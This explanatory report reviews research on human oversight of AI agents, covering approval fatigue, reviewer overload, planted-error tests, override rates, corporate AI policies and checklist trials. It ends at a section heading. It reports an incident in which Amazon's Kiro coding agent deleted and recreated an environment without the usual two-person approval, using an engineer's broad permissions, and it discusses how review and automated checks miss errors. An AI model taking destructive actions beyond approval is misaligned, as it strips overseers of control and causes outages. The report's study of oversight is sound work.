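*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports limited success in helping reviewers with a better display. Its three studies, of 12 people each, used Magentic-UI, the research system that asks for approval before irreversible actions. In the first study, people working with the agent gave the wrong answer in ten of twelve completed attempts to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. In another task, a participant trusted a log that listed three items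 added to a food order, though the cart in the browser held two.

For the last study, the researchers built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they were without the display. The study had only 12 participants, so a modest improvement in accuracy could easily have gone unnoticed.

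People who accepted a wrong answer often cited the reasonable process behind it. A neat account of the agent's steps can therefore make a bad action look better. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that designers build agents to choose how their own work is presented, and that the people overseeing them need a view of that work that doesn't depend on the agent. In the shop, the approval screen could show the courier's tracking record next to the agent's summary of it.

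### Does adding a person improve the decision?

The older research suggests that whether human approval catches mistakes depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

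Such reviews report effect sizes in standard deviations so that researchers can compare experiments that used different scales. People and AI together scored 0.23 standard deviations lower overall than the better of the two alone. They scored 0.46 higher where people were better than the AI, and 0.54 lower where the AI was better.

In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI's advice. The AI was also right 73% of the time when identifying birds, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right.

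An approval step that helps a company now could therefore make decisions worse as the agent improves, even if the supervisor performs as well as before. But these experiments mostly measured average accuracy on many similar cases, with a person choosing between a few options. A reviewer of an agent's actions may be there to stop the one command in 10,000 that deletes a database. She could be slightly worse than the agent on ordinary cases and still be worth having if she reliably stopped that command, though the results from Anthropic's testers give reason to doubt that she would.

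*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight the policies require. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. When American judges overruled risk scores, they often did so to detain defendants whose scores favored release. Green also cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system.

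Human reviewers do sometimes catch mistakes. Green mentions child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He wants agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence for public review. He doesn't conclude that agencies should let algorithms decide alone.

He also worries that requiring human oversight can make a faulty system look safe enough to buy, and then leave a junior employee to take the blame for its errors.

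### When the work outgrows the reviewers

Even good reviewers have limited time, and AI agents can produce work much faster than a company can hire people to check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company that faced this problem. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double output per engineer within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. Pull requests are packages of code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product.

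The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company roughly reached the target in the tenth month. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
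| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| A human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

In early 2025, about 61% of the company's pull requests had no written comment from a human reviewer. A little over a year later, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests in the same amount of time, and about 79% had no such comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

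This did no visible damage. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss outages, code that is hard to maintain and defects that nobody has found yet. The automated reviewers may also have made up for the missing human ones, or many of the old comments may never have prevented much, and the data can't separate these explanations.

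The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools, so its reviewers probably had a steeper increase than most. The change looks smaller elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes without traceable AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few busy contributors may account for it.

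*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by a person working with AI were closed without explicit review. When people do review AI-written code, it can take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

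A playbook can prevent some of this by stating next to each approval rule how many cases reviewers can properly check in a day. It should also name the person who has to add reviewers or raise the limit when the agent sends more than that.

### What Amazon changed after its outages

In March 2026, news organisations linked a series of outages in Amazon's online shop to its use of AI and reported new rules for approving code. The best-known claim was that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon denies this, and in its own statement Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false. The rule should therefore count as unconfirmed.

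There is better evidence that Amazon adopted a broader, temporary rule. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review each change and record it in an internal approval tool. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff the company would add "controlled friction" to its most critical systems. The rule could be consistent with Amazon's denial if it covered all changes to these systems, whether or not anyone had used AI.

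The causes are also disputed. Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, reports that a document for an internal meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

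Amazon gives this as a reason not to blame AI, and the AI did not change anything by itself. But its advice had to go through a person before it could affect a live system, and that person did not stop the bad advice.

The outage on 5 March led to 6.3 million lost orders, according to documents NDTV describes, and followed a change that skipped the formal documentation and approval process. Requiring a second reviewer doesn't help if engineers can deploy without any review. Software that blocks any change without two recorded approvals would have stopped this one.

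An earlier incident at Amazon's cloud business involved a similar weakness. Gizmodo, citing the Financial Times, reports that the coding agent Kiro decided to delete and recreate an environment, which caused an outage in part of mainland China. Kiro normally needed two people's approval, but it was working with the permissions of an engineer who had unusually broad access, so it could act without that approval. Amazon says that the event had little impact and that the company has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

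If two reviewers each catch 13.6% of errors independently, together they catch about 25% (1 − 0.864²). In practice, the second reviewer often knows that a colleague has already approved the change, and may look less carefully because of it. Amazon hasn't published how many errors the extra reviews caught.

### Fewer and larger checkpoints

If reviewers become less attentive with each approval prompt, a company can get better reviews by sending them fewer prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that sending that reviewer more actions can make the system less safe. This result comes from a model and not a study of people, but Anthropic's figures allow a rough check of it.

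Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions in a day and one is dangerous. If a person reviews all 200, the dangerous one will probably arrive after the fiftieth prompt, when the testers' catch rate was about 5%. Now suppose a filter sends the person only the 20 riskiest actions and includes the dangerous one nine times out of ten. At the early-session catch rate of 17%, the person would catch it about 15% of the time, which is three times as often but still low. Cutting the number of prompts helps mainly if the company also uses the saved time to review the remaining ones more carefully.

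At a larger checkpoint, the person judges a plan or a finished piece of work instead of a single command. The shop's supervisor could approve "refund these 40 customers whose parcels were on the lost truck" after checking the list against the courier's report. A single request like this makes more sense to a person than 40 separate pop-ups, and the 39% rejection rate for plans at least suggests that users read them.

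Approving a plan doesn't catch errors in carrying it out. An agent with permission to refund those 40 customers could still pay one of them twice. The payment system should therefore enforce the approved list and amounts, and someone should compare the result with the plan afterwards.

The reviewer also needs more choices than yes and no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a feature of Amazon's Bedrock Agents that hands control back to a person, who can change an action's details or add missing information before the action runs. A supervisor who has to fill in the refund amount herself must at least look at the order. This takes longer than approving an amount already filled in, so the shop should keep it for large refunds.

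### Planting errors to test the reviewers

A company can measure its own d as Anthropic did, by slipping known errors into the queue. For the shop, one such error might be a refund for a parcel that the courier's record shows as delivered. The software should change only what the supervisor sees, so that no money is paid out if the supervisor approves the test refund.

The planted errors have to be ones that a good reviewer would recognise, but reviewers often disagree about risk. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the shop's own experts can't agree that a refund is wrong, that refund is a bad test for a supervisor. But if every planted error is obvious, the result will overstate how well she catches real ones.

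A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a supervisor catches. One who catches 16 of 20 planted errors scores 80%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. It is better to pool the results and use them to judge the approval process. If the results also affect individual pay, supervisors have an incentive to look for the planted errors and neglect everything else.

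Planted errors might improve attention as well as measure it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants dealt with 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The groups were very small and the tasks varied in difficulty. If the effect is real, one planted error a month is too few to keep people alert.

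The effect of feedback may last longer. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and their success with silent defects rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They had also had more practice by then, so we can't attribute the whole gain to feedback. But giving feedback takes little effort, and a company that plants an error without ever telling the supervisor about it loses much of the exercise's value.

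Tests with planted errors can also raise the catch rate they are meant to measure. If 0.5% of real refunds are wrong and the shop plants errors in another 2%, the supervisor sees five times as many errors as before and will probably pay more attention. The measured rate therefore holds only while the tests continue.

### Override rates and response times

Most companies will start with the override rate, because their software already records which proposals reviewers reject or change. The rate depends on both the agent and the reviewer. If reviewers wrongly reject a share f of the correct proposals, then

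override rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f.

Take f as zero for simplicity. Two very different departments can then report the same number:

| Per 1,000 payments | Good agent, attentive reviewer | Poor agent, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments proposed | 5 | 33 |
| Share the reviewer catches | 90% | 13.6% |
| Payments rejected | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Wrong payments that go through | 0.5 | 28.5 |

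Both agents have an override rate of 0.45%, but one lets through 57 times as many wrong payments as the other. A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell them apart and might give both more autonomy.

Planting errors solves this by giving an estimate of d, the share of errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 13.6% of the planted errors and reject 0.45% of real payments, the agent's error rate is about 0.45% ÷ 0.136 = 3.3%. Carefully rechecking a random sample of approved payments would also reveal the errors that reviewers missed, without deceiving them.

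Changes in the override rate are more useful than its level. If overrides fall by half in the week after a new model arrives, the model may be better, but the same drop while two supervisors are on holiday probably means the remaining one is overloaded. A rise could come from a worse agent or from a reviewer who has started rejecting good proposals.

Response times are useful only for spotting bad reviews. Nobody reads a four-page justification in three seconds, so the shop can treat an approval that fast as no review at all. But a supervisor who takes six minutes may have checked the order or may have been doing something else. Once a company sets a minimum time, people will also learn to wait it out.

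More activity on the screen isn't a reliable sign of care either. In the programming experiment, people who dealt with a silent defect spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for the others, presumably because they were reading or thinking. The researchers also recorded eye movements, heart rate and breathing, but none of these reliably separated good oversight from bad, so there seems to be little case for monitoring supervisors with sensors.

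### Handing the review to software

Given the gap between 13.6% and 89%, a company could reasonably let software do the routine approving, since software can check every action without getting tired. Anthropic has made that choice for most of its users, and the software company that He and colleagues studied drifted into a similar arrangement.

Not every automated check is reliable. In Im's tests on older models, a checking model did not significantly reduce forbidden changes because it lacked the facts it needed. A tired supervisor might miss a particular kind of fraud one day and catch it the next, but an automated check that accepts it once will probably keep accepting it, so a thief who finds the gap can use it repeatedly.

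People are also a weak backup for the automated check. When auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Those sessions probably have the most dangerous requests. The user may not have seen a prompt for hours, so fatigue from clicking is less of a problem, but she may not know what the agent has been doing.

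Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. That is sensible only if they know the system, see what will change and have time to check it, rather than clicking through the same prompts Anthropic's testers failed on. Where the law requires a person to weigh the evidence about someone's job or loan, a good classifier cannot replace that person.

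People may be more useful watching an agent than approving its steps. The Singapore Consensus cites Anthropic's measurements of how people use agents, in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often, perhaps because they had learned when to check on it. Watching works for a coding task that someone can stop halfway, but much less well for a payment, which can't be stopped once the agent sends it.

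The shop could let the software screen every refund and hold the suspicious ones, so that its supervisor investigates ten a day using the courier's records instead of clicking through 200. Someone should also check a random sample of the refunds the software passed, because this is the only way to find its misses before a customer or a thief does.

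## Do written rules change what employees and companies do?

Most large companies seem to have some written rules on AI, but in most surveys about half or more of employees admit to using AI without approval. Companies that govern AI more closely tend to report better results, though the surveys can't show that the rules are the reason. Nobody appears to have published a randomised test of an AI playbook, so the closest experiments involve operating theatres and a code of ethics for programmers.

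### How many companies have written rules?

Estimates run from about a third of companies to almost nine in ten, mainly because the surveys asked different people about different things.

The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, polled 536 IT and security professionals in 2026, all from organisations that used AI or planned to. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 41% said their organisation used generative AI for security tasks under strict policy, 39% said it did so informally, with no policy, and 13% said it wanted to but didn't yet. The question covered only security work, such as reading logs, so a company in the informal group could still have a careful rule about refunds. Backslash, a security company, sponsored the survey.

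Security leaders, surveyed in a separate module, were more likely than the main sample to say their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk (50% of 57 leaders, compared with 36%). Bromiley considers the gap real because the wording was identical. But with so few leaders, a 14-point gap is barely larger than chance could produce, and the two groups may have worked for different organisations. Bromiley also infers that some leaders reported both a formal programme and an early-stage one, because 44% chose the latter, but the two figures total only 94%, so they don't require any overlap. One respondent described the job as "Draft governance and provide advice for leadership to ignore."

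IBM's yearly study of data breaches gives a lower figure, but it covers only companies that have had a breach. IBM, which sells security software, sponsored the latest edition of the study, covering 602 organisations (IBM, 2026). According to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), 32% of them had an AI governance policy, 33% were still developing one and 35% had none. A year earlier, 37% had a finished policy. The study draws a new sample each year, so a five-point fall between samples of this size could be chance. Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports a somewhat clearer decline, from 45% to 38%, in the share that required IT approval before deploying AI.

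A policy also needs someone to check whether people follow it. IBM (2025) found that, among breached companies with a policy, only 34% regularly audited for unapproved AI, so about one in eight of all breached companies had both a policy and regular audits.

*Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) reports a survey in which 86% of office workers at large companies thought their company had a formal AI policy. Janke wrote it for PagerDuty, which commissioned the survey and sells software for handling IT incidents.

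EY (2025) came closer to asking about autonomy. It surveyed 975 executives at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. Two-thirds of the companies let employees build or deploy their own AI agents in some form, and 60% of those had formal, company-wide policies for it. Roughly a quarter of all the companies therefore allowed it without such a policy.

A one-page notice banning staff from pasting customer data into a chatbot could count as a policy in several of these surveys, so the share of companies with a full playbook is probably much lower than the share with a policy.

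### How many employees follow the rules?

Five recent surveys asked employees about AI use outside their company's rules. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) ran the largest at the University of Melbourne with KPMG and reported it in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. TechInformed gives the survey's dates and describes the behaviour as breaching company policy. The other four surveys come from companies with something to sell or publicise: Okta (*AI Agents at Work 2026*), PagerDuty, the security news site Cybernews (summarised by MarketingProfs), and the computer maker Lenovo (covered in HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*).

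| Source | Whom the survey asked | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | More than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | Inappropriate use, including breaches of company policy | Almost half |
| MarketingProfs | 1,003 employed US adults, August 2025 | Using tools the employer hasn't approved | 59% |
| HCAMag | 6,000 employees of organisations with at least 1,000 staff, December 2025 and January 2026 | Using AI without IT oversight | Up to a third |
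| Okta | 492 knowledge workers who use AI, March 2026 | Ever using an AI tool without explicit approval from IT or security | 52% |
| Janke | 1,250 office workers outside IT, at companies with at least $500 million in revenue, April 2026 | Using AI while believing that company policy didn't permit it | 66% |

Okta's wording is broad enough to count an employee who once tried an online grammar checker, even if the company had no rule against it. Only 24% said they used unapproved tools regularly. PagerDuty's wording is much stricter because it counts only employees who believed the use was forbidden, yet it oddly produced the highest figure. Janke also describes the 66% as a share of all office workers in one place and as a share of those who have used AI in another. The exact number is therefore doubtful, but even the lowest figure in the table means that a company with 3,000 employees could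 have about a thousand using AI that its IT department doesn't oversee.

Among respondents to Okta's survey who used unapproved tools, 80% said it was easier to use their own accounts, 78% said their team already used the tool and considered it normal, and 57% said the approval process was too slow or difficult. About half said the approved tools didn't meet their needs. Only 6% said they hadn't known they needed approval, so ignorance of the rules explains little of the unapproved use.

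Employees may know they need approval without knowing what the policy permits. Okta found that 65% of executives called their company's AI policy "very clear", compared with 43% of knowledge workers. Okta counts the other 57% of workers as finding the policy unclear, hard to find or non-existent, but that group may include people who found it fairly clear.

Managers often go along with the rule-breaking. In the Cybernews survey, 57% of those using unapproved tools said their direct manager knew and supported it. Executives and senior managers were the most likely to use such tools themselves. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, which seems to describe the same survey, adds that 52% of employees got approved AI tools from their employer, but only 33% said these fully met their needs. In PagerDuty's survey, 81% of respondents thought their company applied its AI rules differently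 to leaders than to everyone else. An employee who sees a supervisor paste customer complaints into a personal chatbot account will probably learn more from that than from the policy.

In a PagerDuty survey, nearly half of the employees who had used AI outside company policy said they had received a warning or some other formal discipline. The survey questioned employees only once, so it can't show whether this changed their behaviour.

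Counting violations is a poor way to judge a policy, because a company with no rules has no violations. In PagerDuty's figures, 72% of AI users at companies with 1,500 or more employees said they had used AI against policy, which is above the overall figure. But only 27% of workers at these larger companies had put customer data into a public AI tool, compared with 40% at smaller ones. Larger companies may have more rules to break and still do better at preventing leaks of customer data. They may also just give fewer employees access to it.

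Written rules might also make people more willing to use AI. A programmer who knows what she may paste into a coding assistant has less reason to avoid it. Gallup lists responsible-use guidelines among the factors associated with stronger adoption, along with manager support, training and a clear strategy. But a company that wants its staff to use AI is also likely to write guidelines, so the association could arise even if the guidelines had no effect.

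### Do companies with rules do better?

Several well-known surveys report that companies with stronger AI governance earn more from AI or suffer less harm from it. The link is plausible, but none of the surveys shows that governance caused the result.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries. It counts a company as an AI high performer if the respondent attributes at least 5% of its operating profit to AI and describes the value as significant. Respondents from the 92 high performers were more likely than the 1,429 others to say that their company had worked out when a model's output needs a human check, and that it was working to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions by AI.

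The high performers also differed in almost everything else McKinsey measured. Nearly three-quarters had fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. They were twice as likely to report committed senior leaders, more than twice as likely to spend over 15% of their technology budget on AI, and 2.7 times as likely to be using agentic AI at scale. McKinsey compares how common each of eleven practices is in the two groups, so this comparison can't separate the effect of a rule about human checks from the effect of higher AI spending.

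Successful use of AI could also lead companies to write rules, instead of the rules leading to success, and the survey results would look the same. A company that puts agents into ten departments will have to decide about human approval more often than one with a single chatbot.

The profit figure is also weak evidence, because respondents estimate it themselves. Suppose a retailer's profit rises by 8% in a year when it introduces agents, opens two shops and raises prices. A manager who spent the year writing the AI playbook may sincerely credit the agents with most of the increase. The same manager also answers the question about governance, so an optimist will tend to give higher answers to both.

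EY's survey has similar problems. Respondents whose companies monitored AI in real time were, in relative terms, 34% more likely to report better revenue growth and 65% more likely to report cost savings. Overall, 48% reported savings, so if half of the respondents' companies had monitoring, about 60% of that half would have reported savings, compared with 36% of the rest. That would be a large gap, but EY calls it a correlation. Companies that can afford real-time monitoring probably also have better data and more engineers.

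EY also claims that companies with monitoring and oversight committees see "far fewer risks". In its survey, 99% of companies reported financial losses from AI-related risks, and the average company had adopted seven of the ten governance measures on EY's list. So companies with most of these measures still had losses, and there were almost no companies without losses to compare them with. The executives were also unreliable judges of their own controls. When EY asked them to pick the right controls for five AI risks, only 12% on average answered correctly, and chief risk officers did slightly worse.

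An earlier report from MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG, *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible* (2022), found a comparable gap. Of the companies with the most developed responsible-AI programmes, 41% reported business benefits from them, compared with 14% of the others. The question was about benefits from the programme itself, so a company that had barely started one had little to report.

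*Building Robust RAI Programs as Third-Party AI Tools Proliferate* (2023) shows why counting incidents can make good governance look bad. Among companies that used seven methods to evaluate AI tools from outside vendors, 51% had uncovered failures, compared with 24% of those that used three. The first group probably found more failures because it checked more thoroughly, not because its tools were twice as faulty. Suppose two shops each pay 100 wrong refunds in a year. One audits its payments and finds 60, while the other waits for complaints and finds ten. The shop that audits records six times as many errors.

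### What IBM's breach costs can show

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* states that a lack of governance and unapproved AI use, which it calls shadow AI, "are driving up breach costs". In the 2026 edition, according to ComplexDiscovery, breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the share of security incidents involving shadow AI more than doubled in a year, to 43%.

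A difference between countries could produce the whole cost gap. Breaches in the United States cost an average of $11.5 million, more than twice the global average, and American workers were also the most likely in Okta's survey to use unapproved AI, at 67%. France and Germany were at about half that rate. Suppose that shadow AI has no effect on costs at all, that 100 of 1,000 breaches are American, and that shadow AI is involved in 67% of the American breaches and 40% of the others:

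| | American breaches, at $11.5 million | Other breaches, at $4.27 million | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| With shadow AI | 67 | 360 | $5.40 million |
| Without shadow AI | 33 | 540 | $4.69 million |
| All | 100 | 900 | $4.99 million |

In this example, breaches with shadow AI cost almost exactly what IBM reports, even though shadow AI adds nothing to the cost. The mix of countries and the 40% are invented, so the example doesn't show that IBM is wrong, only that comparing averages can't tell the two explanations apart. ComplexDiscovery notes that IBM's method examines each cost factor in isolation and doesn't establish causation. IBM's costs are also extrapolations, not figures from the companies' accounts.

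Every company in the sample had a breach, so the study can't show whether a policy prevents breaches. A company whose rule against uploading customer records stopped a leak last year may not be in the data.

IBM's most persuasive figure is about system-level access controls, not written rules. *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of the organisations with a breach of an AI model or application lacked proper access controls on their AI. Across the whole sample, 40% used such controls and about 21% had an AI-related breach. If both questions about access controls measured the same thing, roughly 32% of the organisations without them had an AI-related breach, compared with 4% of those with them.

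This is still a correlation, and a company that has just had an AI breach is more likely to admit that its controls weren't "proper". But the gap is much larger than the cost difference for shadow AI, and it is easy to see how the control would work, since an intruder who can't log in to the model can't use it, whether or not the company has a policy.

### What happened when hospitals adopted a checklist

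Surgical checklists are probably the closest thing to a playbook that researchers have tested thoroughly. Both list steps that skilled, busy people must not skip.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) describes the introduction of a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, including Toronto, New Delhi and Seattle. The surgical team goes through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Its items include the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether any sponges are missing. The researchers compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated afterwards, and deaths fell by almost half.

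Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of a surgical checklist, which allowed a much larger test of the idea. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with about 106,000 in the three months after. Neither deaths nor complications changed significantly.

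*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen and colleagues, 2015) describes a randomised trial in Norway. Five surgical specialties at two hospitals started using the checklist one after another, in random order. Complications fell sharply. Deaths also fell, but the drop could have been due to chance.

| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
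|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Two Norwegian hospitals | 1.6% | 1.0% | 19.9% | 11.5% |

Checklists may still have reduced deaths in Ontario. The study's margin of error runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, and a 20% fall would save many lives in a province that size. But the study rules out an effect as large as the fall of about 47% in the odds of death at the eight hospitals.

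The eight hospitals and those in Ontario may have used the checklist differently. At the eight hospitals, local study teams introduced it with lectures, written material or direct guidance, and the researchers measured whether surgical teams carried out six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. The share of patients who got all six rose from 34% to 57%, so behaviour changed. Hospitals in Ontario reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but a nurse can fill in all nineteen items after the surgeon has left, so these reports don't show whether teams did the checks during surgery.

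Ontario also had less room for improvement. Its death rate before the checklist was already lower than the rate at the eight hospitals after they adopted it, although the mix of patients and operations differed. If most surgical teams there already counted sponges and gave antibiotics on time, a form reminding them to do so couldn't save many patients.

Study design may explain part of the difference. The eight-hospital study had no comparison group over the same months, and the staff knew that researchers were watching, which can improve behaviour for a while. The Norwegian trial did have a comparison group, because some specialties started using the checklist later than others. But it covered only two hospitals, so it can't show what would happen if a government imposed the checklist on a hundred.

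### What happened when programmers read a code of ethics

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested a more general kind of document in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The ACM is the main professional association for computing. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios that called for ethical decisions. They told some participants to consider the ACM's code and gave the others no such instruction. The code had no observable effect on the answers.

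With 168 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect. If the two groups were equal in size, a difference of less than about 15 percentage points on any one yes-or-no decision could easily have been chance. The participants also answered questions about imaginary situations, and people may use a code differently when their own job is at stake. Still, the conditions favoured the code, since participants had it in front of them minutes before they decided, which is a much stronger reminder than an employee has eight months after signing an AI policy.

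The checklist leaves less to the reader's judgment than the code does. Each checklist item specifies an action and when to do it, and colleagues in the room can hear whether anyone does it. The code's rules are general, such as avoiding harm and being honest, and most people already believe they follow them. Schabert and Peters found that AI agents also did better with more specific instructions.

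A playbook usually contains both kinds of text. "The supervisor opens the courier's record before approving a refund above $100" resembles a checklist item, while "Use AI responsibly and keep humans in control" resembles the code. If the results from other fields carry over, the shop should expect the first sentence to affect behavior more than the second, and only if someone notices when a supervisor skips the step. A company could test this guess directly.

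### How to test a playbook

A company can copy the Norwegian design, called a stepped-wedge trial, in which every team eventually gets the playbook, but in random order. Many companies introduce new rules gradually anyway, so randomizing the order takes little extra effort.

Suppose a retailer has 24 customer-service teams, each with a refund agent. It sorts them at random into four groups of six and starts one group every two months:

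| | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 | Months 7–8 | Months 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Old practice | Playbook | Playbook | Playbook | Playbook |
| Group 2 | Old practice | Old practice | Playbook | Playbook | Playbook |
| Group 3 | Old practice | Old practice | Old practice | Playbook | Playbook |
| Group 4 | Old practice | Old practice | Old practice | Old practice | Playbook |

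A trial of a playbook should randomise whole teams, because colleagues talk to each other and share a manager. If half of one team had the playbook, the other half would soon copy it.

The retailer also has to decide what each team receives as part of the playbook. If a team receives the written rules, an hour of training and a new payment cap on the same day, and errors fall, the cap alone may have caused the drop. To test the written rules, the retailer should give every team the same software limits in month 1 and stagger only the document and the training. Anything the law requires must also apply to every team from the start.

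The main outcome could be the number of wrong refunds per 1,000, including those that nobody complained about. Auditors could estimate it by checking a random sample of refunds from every team, without knowing which teams have started using the playbook. Reported incidents would be a poor measure, because people report more of them when a playbook is good. The retailer should also record how long customers wait, because a playbook that halves errors but triples delays may not be worth having. For unapproved AI use, network logs are better evidence than a questionnaire, although they miss use on employees' own phones.

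The analysis compares each team with its own past and with the other teams in the same months. For team i in month t, the error rate is

error rate = aᵢ + bₜ + e × Pᵢₜ + chance,

where aᵢ is the team's usual error rate, bₜ is whatever affected all the teams that month, and Pᵢₜ is 1 if the team has the playbook and 0 if it doesn't. The effect of the playbook is e. Suppose group 1's errors fall from 30 to 18 per 1,000 refunds after it starts. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the playbook with a fall of 12. But if errors in the other groups fell from 30 to 24 over the same months, perhaps because the vendor improved the model, the playbook's share is only 6.

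With only 24 teams, the retailer should also check how easily chance could have produced the result. It can recalculate the effect for thousands of other orders the lottery might have drawn. If fewer than 5% of them give an effect at least as large as the one it observed, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The test would need about 3,800 audited refunds under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 3% to 2%, if errors were independent of one another. Refunds handled by the same team tend to go wrong for the same reasons, which raises the number needed, but comparing each team with its own past lowers it. At two minutes each, 7,600 audits across both conditions would take about 250 hours, which seems manageable for a retailer with 24 teams.

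Employees who move between teams could still spoil the test by taking the new habits with them, which would make the playbook look weaker than it is. The people who wrote the playbook may also give extra help to the first group and lose interest by the fourth. The retailer should write down its main outcome and its method before the first team starts, and have someone who didn't write the playbook do the analysis. If it publishes the result only when favourable, other companies will learn very little.

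The AI agents' instructions are easier to test. The retailer can randomly give an agent the old or the new wording on each ticket, as long as the agent doesn't carry memories between tickets. Such a test could take only days.

Disasters are too rare for any single company to test whether a playbook prevents them. If 2% of companies had a serious AI incident each year and a playbook halved that, a trial would need to follow about 2,300 companies with a playbook and 2,300 without one for a year. A government or a large insurer might be able to run a trial that large. Singapore, for example, could offer companies hands-on help with its framework, give it to a randomly chosen half of the applicants in the first year and the rest in the second, and have outside auditors count the incidents in both groups.

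## What is the case for and against writing the rules down?

Nobody seems to have tested a whole AI playbook, so a company deciding whether to write one has to rely partly on argument. The case for writing rules down is strong when a decision comes up often and in much the same form, and it gets weaker as decisions become rarer and more varied.

Suppose a retailer receives 1,000 supplier invoices a month. Its payment agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record. It pays if all three match, the amount is at most $5,000 and the money is going to the bank account on file. Accounts clerks handle everything else. The retailer could write these rules down, or it could tell the agent and the clerks to pay what the company owes and sort out any problems later.

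### What a written rule does for the departments

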